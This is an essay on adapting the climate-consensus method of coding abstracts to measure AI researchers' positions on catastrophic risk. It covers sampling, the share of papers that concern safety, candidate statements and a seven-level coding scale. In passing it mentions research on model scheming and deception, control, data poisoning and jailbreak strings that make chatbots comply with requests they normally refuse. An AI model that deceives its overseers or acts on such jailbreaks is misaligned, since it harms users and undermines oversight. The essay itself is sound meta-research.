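# What coding the AI research literature for positions on catastrophic risk would find

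## How abstract coding measures agreement in a research literature

Abstract coding measures how far a body of research agrees on a claim. Coders read the abstracts of many papers and use fixed written rules to classify each paper as endorsing the claim, rejecting it, or not addressing it. The best-known result comes from climate science, where about 97 percent of papers that take a position on the cause of global warming state or imply that humans are responsible.

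AI has no such figure, though the public dispute over its risks seems to call for one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered signatures from AI experts and public figures for a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In their review of the debate, *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that critics consider the idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded. The signatures show that some experts are worried, but not what share of them are, because nobody counts the people who read the statement and did not sign.

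Applying the climate procedure to AI papers would not be especially hard, since language models have already sorted the abstracts of almost 70,000 of them by written rules for other purposes. It is much less clear that the resulting percentage would measure agreement among experts. The way researchers produced the climate figure helps explain why.

### The climate study

For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues ran a keyword search of the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. They searched for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and found 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that had not gone through peer review, 288 that were not about climate and 47 that had no abstract. That left 11,944 papers by 29,083 authors in 1,980 journals.

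Twenty-four volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against human-caused warming, then read the abstracts. Twelve of them did over 97% of the work. A web system assigned abstracts at random and showed raters only the title and text. It hid the authors' names and affiliations, the journal and the date, because a rater who knows that a famous sceptic wrote a paper may well find scepticism in it. Two people rated each abstract independently, then compared their ratings, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

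The raters used a scale with seven levels:

| Level | Content of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the primary cause of recent warming |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much of it |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming, for example by presenting carbon storage in soil as a remedy |
| 4 | Takes no position, or describes the human role as uncertain |
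| 5 | Implies that humans have had little effect, for example by proposing a natural main cause |
| 6 | Explicitly denies or minimises the human role, without a figure |
| 7 | States that humans are causing less than half of the warming |

To report their results, Cook and colleagues merged levels 1 to 3 into "endorse" and levels 5 to 7 into "reject". They also re-examined a random sample of 1,000 level 4 abstracts to separate those that call the cause uncertain from those that don't mention it. In the final tally, 3,896 abstracts (32.6%) endorsed human-caused warming, 7,930 (66.4%) took no position, 78 (0.7%) rejected it and 40 (0.3%) were uncertain.

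None of these numbers is anywhere near 97. The famous figure appears only when the silent papers leave the denominator:

3,896 + 78 + 40 = 4,014 abstracts with a position

3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%

The same thing happens if one counts people instead of papers. People who wrote endorsing abstracts made up 34.8% of all authors in the sample and 98.4% of those whose abstracts expressed a position.

Both endorsement rates are correct, but they measure different things. About a third of abstracts on global warming attribute it to humans, as do nearly all of the abstracts that say anything about the cause. The second rate does not depend on how many abstracts take no position. Had the search returned another 100,000 of those, the first rate would have fallen to about 3.5% and the second would still be 97.1%. Cook and colleagues suggested that so many abstracts took no position because scientists rarely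 restate what everyone in the field accepts, and authors' ratings of their own papers gave this some support. But the endorsement rates alone cannot establish that explanation, and the evidence for it in climate science does not transfer to another field.

### What the method offers over a questionnaire, and what it needs

The obvious alternative is to ask AI researchers directly, and they have received a fair number of questionnaires about catastrophic risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe).

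With a questionnaire, researchers can put the exact question to the people whose views they want to measure, but many of those people do not reply. Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 climate authors and heard back from 1,200, a response rate of 14%. If people with strong views reply more often than others, the answers will misrepresent the field, and it is hard to tell by how much. Abstract coding avoids this problem because the coders rate every abstract that the search returns.

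Abstract coding has a second advantage over a questionnaire, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Respondents to a questionnaire risk nothing by giving an opinion, whereas a published paper contains statements that its authors chose to put their names to and that reviewers have read. But reviewers mainly check a paper's results. They have much less reason to dispute a sentence of background or motivation, which is often all that a coder looking for a position will have.

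In climate science, abstract coding and expert surveys led to the same conclusion. Cook and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 97 to 98% of publishing climate experts agreed that humans are causing warming. This match is reassuring, but climate science suits abstract coding unusually well.

Coders first need a field with reasonably clear boundaries. Even for climate, the number of papers depended heavily on the search terms. Over the same years, a search for "climate change" returned 43,548 papers and one for "climate" returned 128,440. The study used the 11,944 papers that matched two particular phrases.

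The coders also need one clear statement to test. Cook and colleagues could use one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2007 the panel had concluded that most of the warming since the mid-20th century was very likely due to human greenhouse gas emissions. A coder can compare an abstract with that statement. AI research has no statement of similar standing. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds early efforts to synthesize the evidence on AI policy but "a complete void on consensus formation". Coders of AI abstracts will therefore have to write their own statement, and their results will depend on how they word it.

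Finally, the papers must be about something on which the statement bears. This is where I think climate research and AI research part ways most sharply, 

because the cause of warming matters to most of what a climate scientist might study. A paper on storing carbon in soil to limit warming makes little sense unless carbon emissions cause warming, so a rater can infer a position from the topic alone. Compare a paper on training an image classifier in half the time. Its authors may fear an AI catastrophe, scoff at the idea or never have thought about it, and the work would look the same.

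### AI research and catastrophic risk

Most current AI research is machine learning, which involves building systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers publish much of it at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. A capabilities paper aims to improve or explain the performance of AI systems and has no safety aim. The image classifier paper is an example.

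Researchers differ on what counts as a safety paper. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use the term for research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. (Interpreting a system means working out what goes on inside it.) They put work on the reliability of narrower or already deployed models in a second class, and work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy in a third, AI ethics. Papers with none of these concerns go into "general ML", their closest category to capabilities papers.

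*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro do. The largest group among the 383 safety papers it reviews deals with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, much of that work would count as reliability rather than safety. A figure for the share of AI papers that concern safety is therefore of little use without the definition used to produce it.

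Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for example by training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Someone might do this work because they fear that a powerful system with the wrong goals would be disastrous, or because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions. The topic of an alignment paper is therefore weaker evidence of its authors' views than the topic of the soil-carbon paper.

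As for the risk itself, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes catastrophes as events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. Existential risks are the extreme case, catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the obvious one, but a permanent dystopia would qualify too. The overview traces catastrophic risk to four sources:

- malicious use, where people deliberately do harm with AI;
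- an AI race, where competition pushes developers or states to deploy unsafe systems;
- organisational risks, which lead to accidents;
- rogue AIs, where the danger comes from the systems themselves.

A researcher may take seriously the danger that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and still regard rogue AI as science fiction. This researcher accepts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but rejects the risk that many readers would think the phrase refers to.

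### The nearest existing studies

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that codes AI abstracts as endorsing or rejecting the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Some studies code abstracts this way on other topics, and others examine catastrophic AI risk using other methods.

Silva and Oduro's analysis is the closest in procedure. It covered 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, nearly six times as many as Cook and colleagues rated. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of the four classes above. A second pass, with a longer set of rules, coded the safety and ethics candidates for their topics, methods, evidence and treatment of harm. The authors then compared samples of the labels with a different model's labels, and one author judged the cases where the two models disagreed.

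They wanted to find out how AI research treats racial harm, and anti-Blackness in particular, so they had no reason to record views on catastrophe. One of their codes records whether an abstract mentions harm that AI causes to people or social groups, but under the coding rules a mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count. Adding a question about catastrophic risk would be simple enough, but the model would have to go back through the whole collection, because the second pass covered only the 8,374 papers that the first had kept.

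The review by Bareis and colleagues is the closest in subject. They searched two journal indexes for papers that combine AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", found 233 entries, and narrowed these to 81 peer-reviewed papers with existential risk as their main focus. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a coding sheet that covered how the paper defines AI and risk, how soon and how probable it considers the danger, and what social and material conditions it discusses.

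Some papers in this collection take positions that could be coded. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another attacks the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, the idea that machine intelligence will increase at an accelerating pace until it far exceeds our own. But the review sorts arguments and assumptions instead of counting the papers on each side, and it gives no figure beyond "a small number" for the papers that dismiss the debate as speculative. The reviewers also criticize the literature for "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Even careful coding of papers about existential risk would leave out nearly everyone who works on AI but writes about something else.

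Other mappings are less closely related. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, group 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk by topic, with AI as one danger among several. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) covers 191 submissions to the two conferences' tracks for papers that argue a point of view. It codes the type of claim, such as a call for a new direction or for changes to an existing practice, rather than opinions about catastrophe, though these papers are a promising place to look for them.

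The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are collecting threat models for another review, *Solving the Right Problem*. Threat models are accounts of the steps by which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, and the three organisations hope to move researchers towards consensus on those steps. They exclude papers on mitigation that assume a threat model without developing one. Coders in a study built like Cook's would have to consider those papers for implicit endorsement.

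## Which papers to sample, and how few of them concern safety

### The search

Anyone who repeats the climate study for AI must first decide which papers to read. Cook and colleagues searched for two phrases, "global warming" and "global climate change". The obvious search terms for AI are either far too broad or far too narrow.

A search for "machine learning" would probably return far more papers than the climate search, which found 12,465 over 21 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024 and classifies some 196,000 of them as machine learning. Coders can handle that volume by drawing a random sample or having a language model do the reading, but most papers from a broad search would give them no position on catastrophic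 risk to record. For example, roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application, such as finding tumours in scans, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, a notice from a Georgetown University data project described below.

Another option is to skip search terms and take every paper that the leading conferences accept, as Silva and Oduro did. This defines the sample clearly and keeps the choice of keywords from biasing the result. But the sample is still broad, and it covers only a small part of the field. Their ten conferences accepted 14,513 papers in 2024, equal to about 6% of Stanford's count for that year. The sample also consists heavily of recent work, because the conferences have grown so fast that half of the papers from 2020 to 2025 date from the last two years.

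The other extreme is to search for "existential risk" together with "AI", which is close to how Bareis and colleagues found their 81 papers. Coders would find plenty of positions in such a collection, but only from people who thought the question worth a paper.

"Global warming" fell between the two. The phrase names a phenomenon and not its cause, so a scientist who blamed the sun would use it as readily as one who blamed carbon dioxide, and so would someone who studied crop yields and had no wish to argue about causes. About a third of the abstracts in the resulting sample took a position on the cause. The search had not picked papers for taking sides, but the disputed claim had some bearing on most of them.

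No phrase in AI serves the same purpose, because the dispute is about something that has not happened. Everyone agrees that AI systems exist, but a search for "artificial intelligence" would again be too broad. Phrases that name the danger, such as "AI risk" or "superintelligence", are too narrow. A climate sceptic publishing on the warming record could hardly avoid the words "global warming", but an AI researcher who considers catastrophe a fantasy may never write "superintelligence" in an abstract, except perhaps to attack the idea.

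There are candidates in between, though each has problems:

- "Large language model" names the systems at the centre of the current dispute. But ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on them between 2019 and 2024, and a paper on summarising hospital notes would match as well as one on deception.
- "Alignment" can mean giving a system the right goals. It can also mean lining up two images of the same object.
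- "Safety" and related words turn up in technical senses that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

The last problem can affect many papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of how the two communities collaborate, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compiled 114 safety keywords by hand from surveys of the field. They then had a language model check each paper that matched a keyword from this list or a similar one for ethics. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that this procedure had labelled as safety and found that their own model had classified 32% of them as general machine learning. Some were about "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error but avoids actions that its data barely cover.

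Safety research, however one identifies it, may be the best candidate for a middle case. The claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk has at least some bearing on this work, and people do it for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe. Its usefulness as a sample depends on how much of it there is and what it contains.

### Safety's share of all AI research

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has made the broadest search for safety research. Analysts at the university defined the term, labelled a set of articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. ETO then built a classifier to predict which label the analysts would give, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

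ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported that safety made up 2% of about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of safety articles at about 30,000. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. Safety's share was still about 2%, because the rest of AI research was growing too.

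The newest tables cover 2019 to 2024. They list articles by country, and one can work out the totals from them. ETO finds 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives these as 21% of the world's safety articles. For AI as a whole, ETO finds 459,932 articles with a Chinese author and gives these as 25%:

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000 safety articles

459,932 / 0.25 ≈ 1,840,000 AI articles

56,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3%

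This is an estimate because the published percentages are rounded, but rounding can't move it far from 3%. It is harder to tell whether safety's share really rose from 2%, because ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields between the two releases, and either change could have affected the figure.

In the same tables, safety accounts for about 4.5% of AI articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese one. A search that misses many Chinese papers would therefore make safety look more common than it is.

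ETO's definition of safety matters more than the difference between 2% and 3%. It includes any research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects, so it covers bias, explanations of a system's outputs, testing, and robustness to noisy data, as well as alignment. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown researchers deliberately chose this over a definition limited to existential risks. The main clusters of safety research that ETO listed include data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from), algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

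ETO's definition of safety research is broad, but it still misses some writing about catastrophe. ETO leaves out research agendas, surveys of researchers and normative arguments about AI ethics, and it treats public policy research as less likely to qualify. A side effect counts only if it follows directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how AI might destabilise some kinds of government would be excluded. Under these rules, a paper on recognising road signs in fog counts as safety research, while one arguing that a race between states will end in an AI catastrophe may well not. The share of papers that argue about catastrophic risk could therefore be higher than 3%.

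### Safety at the leading conferences

Two studies from 2026 use a narrower definition. One covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2019 to 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes, and put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the class for safety research on the most advanced systems and on misalignment. In the other study, Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1%, among 69,290 from the same three conferences and seven more: one on AI in general (AAAI), three on language processing, and three on ethics and society.

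Year by year, the two studies give almost the same picture:

| Year | Safety's share at three conferences (2026 classification) | Safety's share at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) | not covered |

The two headline figures, 8.3% and 6.4%, differ mostly because they cover different years. Safety's share has risen by about two percentage points a year since 2023, so a study that stops in 2025 will show a lower share than one that runs into 2026. Pooling the years hides this rise. A coder who sampled evenly from Silva and Oduro's whole collection would get 3.1% safety papers, half the share in the latest year.

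The close match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because similar models given similar instructions would be expected to agree. Both studies used models from DeepSeek, and their four classes have almost the same names.

Changing the definition of safety has a much larger effect, though the totals can hide it. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, including workshop papers and tutorials, and found 2,874 that matched only safety keywords. That share, 2.8%, is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but the two sets contain largely different papers. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers and found that their own model had classified 27% as safety. It had classified another 31% as reliability, because Silva and Oduro, unlike Roytburg and Miller, don't count robustness and related work as safety.

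Keyword counts give yet another estimate. Stanford HAI searched six conferences for terms related to "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025. That is about 4% of all papers at those conferences, based on Silva and Oduro's totals. Responsible AI as a whole made up around 8% of papers at the four general conferences. Stanford describes this share as flat since 2019, so it does not show the growth in safety research.

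ETO uses the broadest definition but arrives at only 3%, while much narrower definitions give 6% or 8%. This is partly because ETO's database includes many applied papers from journals and smaller conferences, where safety research is presumably rarer than at NeurIPS. ETO also pools six years, and safety was a much smaller topic in most of them. None of these percentages is the true share of safety in AI research, so anyone running a coding study would have to state which one their sample resembles.

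### Research by AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish a larger share of safety papers than average, at least under broad definitions of safety. In ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, 326 of the 4,641 articles with a Microsoft author concern safety, or 7%. Meta's share is also about 7%, and that of the Chinese company Alibaba is 3.4%.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers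 and 12% of the universities'.

These shares are far above the conference figures, but they measure something different. The total includes only generative AI, so it leaves out most of the image recognition and robotics papers that lower safety's share elsewhere. The safety category also includes bias and problems in everyday products. The comparison between companies and universities is more useful than either percentage alone, because the same rules apply to both.

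*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focused more closely on catastrophic risk. It covered research that could help developers build systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not count the companies' other papers, so their study does not show what share of the companies' papers these 80 made up.

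Thirty-one of those papers were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpreting what goes on inside a model. Nine evaluated whether models had dangerous capabilities, and three studied whether AI systems tend to seek power. None was mainly about controlling a model that might be working against its developers. The largest group also has the most obvious commercial value, because training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less harmful. Delaney and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

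A smaller exercise shows how much the results depend on what companies choose to release. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. Safety's share appeared to rise at OpenAI and fall at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate website. A more fundamental objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so a large part of the total is missing when safety's share is calculated. Finke had already described the measurement as accurate but its connection to the quantity of interest as dubious, which seems fair.

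Companies might also hold back safety research. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons, including that publishing it could help competitors or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. A company's published papers are therefore a poor guide to how much of its effort goes into safety, and an even worse guide to what its researchers believe.

### What the safety papers are about

Suppose a coder sets all of this aside and reads only safety papers, under the narrow definition. Most of them still turn out to be about something other than catastrophe. Silva and Oduro assigned each of their 2,182 safety papers one main topic, and three topics account for 72% of the total:

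- interpretability, with 761 papers;
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, with 422;
- alignment training, with 398.

Far fewer papers cover the topics closest to the public argument about catastrophe. Scheming and deception, where a model hides its aims or misleads people, is the main topic of 14 papers. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have 11, control has two, and biorisk, the danger that AI will help someone cause an epidemic, has one. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety research and 0.04% of the whole collection. Cook and colleagues rated about 12,000 abstracts. A random sample of that size from the 69,290 in this collection would contain about 380 safety papers, including about five on these four topics.

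The 2026 classification of three conferences sorts 2,328 safety papers by main topic. It assigns 55 to dangerous-capability evaluations, 34 to scheming and deception, nine to control and three to biorisk, for a total of 101, or 4.3%. That is over three times the share Silva and Oduro found. The extra year may explain some of the difference, because these topics are new, and the rest probably comes from how each model sorted borderline papers.

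The growth of safety research has not added much of the more speculative work either. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. That is about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while safety research as a whole grew from 34 papers to 1,282. Most of the new papers are about breaking or restraining the kind of language models that people already use.

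Silva and Oduro conclude from the 28 papers that research on catastrophic risk is nearly absent from the safety literature. This is reasonable as a statement about main topics, but it does not show how many papers mention catastrophe or how many have authors who believe AI poses a catastrophic risk. Each paper gets only one main topic, so a red-teaming paper that tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent counts as red-teaming, and an interpretability paper that opens with the claim that advanced AI could escape human control counts as interpretability. Conversely, authors can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses without saying that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

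Their coding of harm comes closer to what an abstract says, but it leaves out catastrophic risk. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 11.3%, count as mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The share ranges from 2% in interpretability to 22% in red-teaming and 46% in the small group of papers on auditing. An abstract that warned of human extinction and named no other harm could be among the other 88.7%, so that figure doesn't show how many safety papers leave out danger to humanity.

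The study also reports that 37% of safety papers frame no harm at all, in the vocabulary of either safety or ethics. This is probably a better clue, because an abstract that names nothing that could go wrong can hardly endorse the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, except by implication. So perhaps a third or more of safety papers would take no position on any strict reading of their abstracts. The remaining 63% would not all be endorsements. The most common harm words in safety abstracts include "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and a researcher can worry about jailbreaks because they might help someone make bioweapons or because they might make a model swear.

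Nobody has yet counted how many of these abstracts mention catastrophic risk. The 2026 classification team considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk but decided against it because it found that language models judged this poorly and that even people sometimes contradicted one another.

### What the indexes leave out

All of these counts rest on formal publications, but much of the explicit argument about AI catastrophe appears elsewhere. A good deal of it is in preprints, which researchers post online before peer review or instead of it. Stanford HAI counts about 62,500 AI publications in preprint repositories in 2024, slightly more than at conferences. Other arguments appear in forum posts, essays and reports from non-profit organisations. The 2026 classification acknowledges that a large part of safety work appears in such places, and describes its results as a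 measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

Companies also publish documents that no conference would review. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. A risk report sets out how likely the company thinks its models are to cause serious harm. Most leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A coder could easily find a position on catastrophic risk in them. Yet Silva and Oduro excluded industry reports from their sample, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, although they collected research posts from company websites.

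The reasons for these exclusions are sensible. Roytburg and Miller omitted preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later appear at a conference, so the same work could enter the sample twice. Cook and colleagues also removed papers that had not been peer reviewed. Forum posts are also hard to define, since the same site may host both a long technical report and a two-paragraph complaint.

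Adding this material would also change whose views the sample represents. People who post about AI catastrophe on a forum devoted to the subject have chosen to be there, much like people who write papers on existential risk. If a developer releases ten models in a year and puts the same paragraph about catastrophic misuse in every system card, a coder could record one company's policy as ten endorsements. But leaving all this material out would miss some researchers' views. A researcher may argue at length in an online essay that AI could kill everyone, then submit to NeurIPS a paper on interpretability whose abstract mentions only the method and the results. Only the paper is in the index, so a coder working from abstracts would record that researcher as silent.

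## The statement to be tested and the rules for coding it

Once coders have a sample, they need a target statement, the exact claim that each abstract endorses, rejects or does not address. For climate science, one was more or less ready-made. AI research has several rival versions, and a paper coded as taking no position on one version can be coded as endorsing or rejecting another.

### An observed trend and a forecast

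The climate statement gives a cause for warming that has already happened, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI has not happened. It might never happen even if the people who warn of it are right about the odds, since an event with a 10% probability usually doesn't occur. A claim about it therefore needs a probability, or a word like "could" or "likely" that expresses one. It also needs to specify which AI systems it covers, over what period, and what it assumes people will do in the meantime to prevent the harm.

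Even the climate study used a stronger and a weaker statement. Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers rated the abstracts, explains that the scale's levels 1 and 7 concern the conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that humans caused most of the recent warming. At levels 2 and 3, an abstract only has to state or imply that humans are causing warming, by whatever amount. Nearly all the endorsements were of this weaker kind. *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, a reply by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) to the economist Richard Tol, counts 64 of the 3,896 endorsements at level 1, 922 at level 2 and 2,910 at level 3.

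Some critics used this difference to dispute the consensus. According to Cook and colleagues, they counted only the abstracts that explicitly endorsed human-caused warming and put a figure on the human share. They then divided by all the abstracts, including those that took no position, to get a consensus of 0.3%. The argument was weak because the stronger statement is also well supported, and the IPCC gave it 95% confidence in 2013. In AI, the weak and strong versions are much further apart. A researcher can consistently believe that AI could kill everyone and that the chance of it is one in a million.

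*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without making clear whether the words differ in meaning. It proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. Coders cannot impose that usage on existing papers, so they would have to code each paper by the harm it describes and ignore the adjective.

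### Four candidate statements

Coders could reasonably test any of these:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is at least 1%, or some other stated threshold.
3. AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless people take countermeasures.
4. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The possibility statement is almost impossible to reject. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a prominent critic, who called the idea that AI systems could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Something very unlikely is still possible, so even Mitchell has not rejected the statement. A study that used it would probably find overwhelming agreement that meant very little.

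A threshold solves this problem, but somebody has to choose it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or more, and at most half answered more than 5%. Whether a majority accepts the statement could therefore depend on whether it says "at least 5%" or "more than 5%".

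The threshold statement also suits a questionnaire far better than an abstract, because survey respondents are asked for a number and researchers seldom have a reason to put one in an abstract. Even in climate science, only 64 of the 3,896 endorsements included the claim that humans were the main cause.

The third statement, that things will go badly if nobody acts, is closer to how people who worry about AI tend to put it. But "nobody acts" is hard to define, because developers already test their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests. If it means a world without any such measures, many sceptics might agree with the statement. If it means no measures beyond the present ones, the statement's meaning changes every year. Optimists can accept the statement too. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a popular argument that people will have chances to intervene before disaster strikes, and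 someone convinced by it can agree that AI would be dangerous without intervention and still expect no catastrophe.

The priority statement comes from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 declaration. Its advantage is that many AI experts have signed it as it stands. But it is a recommendation and gives no probability, so one signatory may put the risk at 1% and another at 50%. Somebody can also reject it without doubting the danger. For example, Swoboda and colleagues describe a "Distraction Argument" that talk of future catastrophes draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now. This is an objection to how problems are ranked, and coding it as a denial of the risk would be a misreading.

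### A seven-level scale for AI

A scale modelled on the climate one needs a single statement. A workable compromise is that AI, present or future, poses a real risk of catastrophe, meaning harm to a large part of humanity. If a paper gives a probability, coders count the risk as real at 1% or more this century. Otherwise, they judge by the paper's wording. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, since no particular probability makes a risk real. The climate scale could use half of the warming as its threshold because "most" has a plain meaning.

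| Level | Content of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 1 | States that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 1%, or that one is likely |
| 2 | States that AI poses a catastrophic risk, without saying how large |
| 3 | Implies a catastrophic risk, for example by presenting a method as a way to stop AI systems from seizing power |
| 4a | Takes no position |
| 4b | States that nobody yet knows whether the risk is real |
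| 5 | Implies that the risk is negligible, for example by treating fear of an AI takeover as a misconception to correct |
| 6 | Explicitly denies or dismisses the risk, without a figure |
| 7 | States that the chance is below 1%, or that such a catastrophe is impossible |

The table is not enough on its own. Coders would also need rules for the cases that come up most often:

- The position must be the authors' own. A report that experts are worried does not count.
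- The harm must be on the scale of a catastrophe. "Unsafe", "harmful" and "misaligned" are too vague.
- Refuting one argument for the risk, or one route to it, is not the same as rejecting the risk.
- Saying that other problems deserve more attention is not a rejection either.

### The scale applied to real abstracts

Performance papers are the simplest to code. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its abstract reports translation scores and training times, so the paper belongs at 4a whatever the target statement is.

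In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found strings of text that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. In the abstract they call the resulting content "objectionable", a word that covers both bomb-making instructions and insults. Under the rule about scale, this paper is also coded 4a.

Alignment papers are harder to code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It says this matters because future superhuman models will behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably. One coder will read this as a description of humanity losing control of AI and choose level 3, while another will see a technical difficulty with no stated harm and choose 4a. The rules slightly favour 4a.

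*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* looks like the safest paper to code as an endorsement. Its abstract begins with the concerns of experts and world leaders, which would not count by themselves, but it then presents the main sources of catastrophic risk as dangers that people should act to reduce, so the paper is coded at level 2. The abstract gives no probability, so the paper would be coded as silent on the threshold statement.

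A paper against the risk can be harder to code. Swoboda and colleagues say that scholars have published hardly any systematic cases against existential risk, and name Müller and Cannon (2022) as an exception. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* argues that the standard argument for existential risk is unsound because its two main premises rely on different notions of intelligence. Its abstract adds that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage. The paper rejects an argument for the risk but leaves open whether the risk is real, so the rules put it at 4a. Many coders would be tempted to choose level 5, and a few might choose level 3 because of the remark about damage.

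Silva and Oduro make a different criticism in their abstract. They object that AI policy has shifted its focus from harms that affect the public now to threats "framed as 'existential risks'". This is a complaint about priorities, and the quotation marks around "existential risks" suggest scepticism without stating it. The abstract is also a 4a on the scale, but it would count as an implied rejection of the priority statement.

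Abstracts about the debate itself can easily mislead a coder. Swoboda and colleagues have "arguments against AI existential risk" in their title, but in the abstract they only promise to reconstruct and assess those arguments. Kauk's title contains a probability of 10%, which looks like level 1, but the number comes from language models and Kauk does not adopt it. Both papers are coded 4a, though a keyword search would probably get both wrong.

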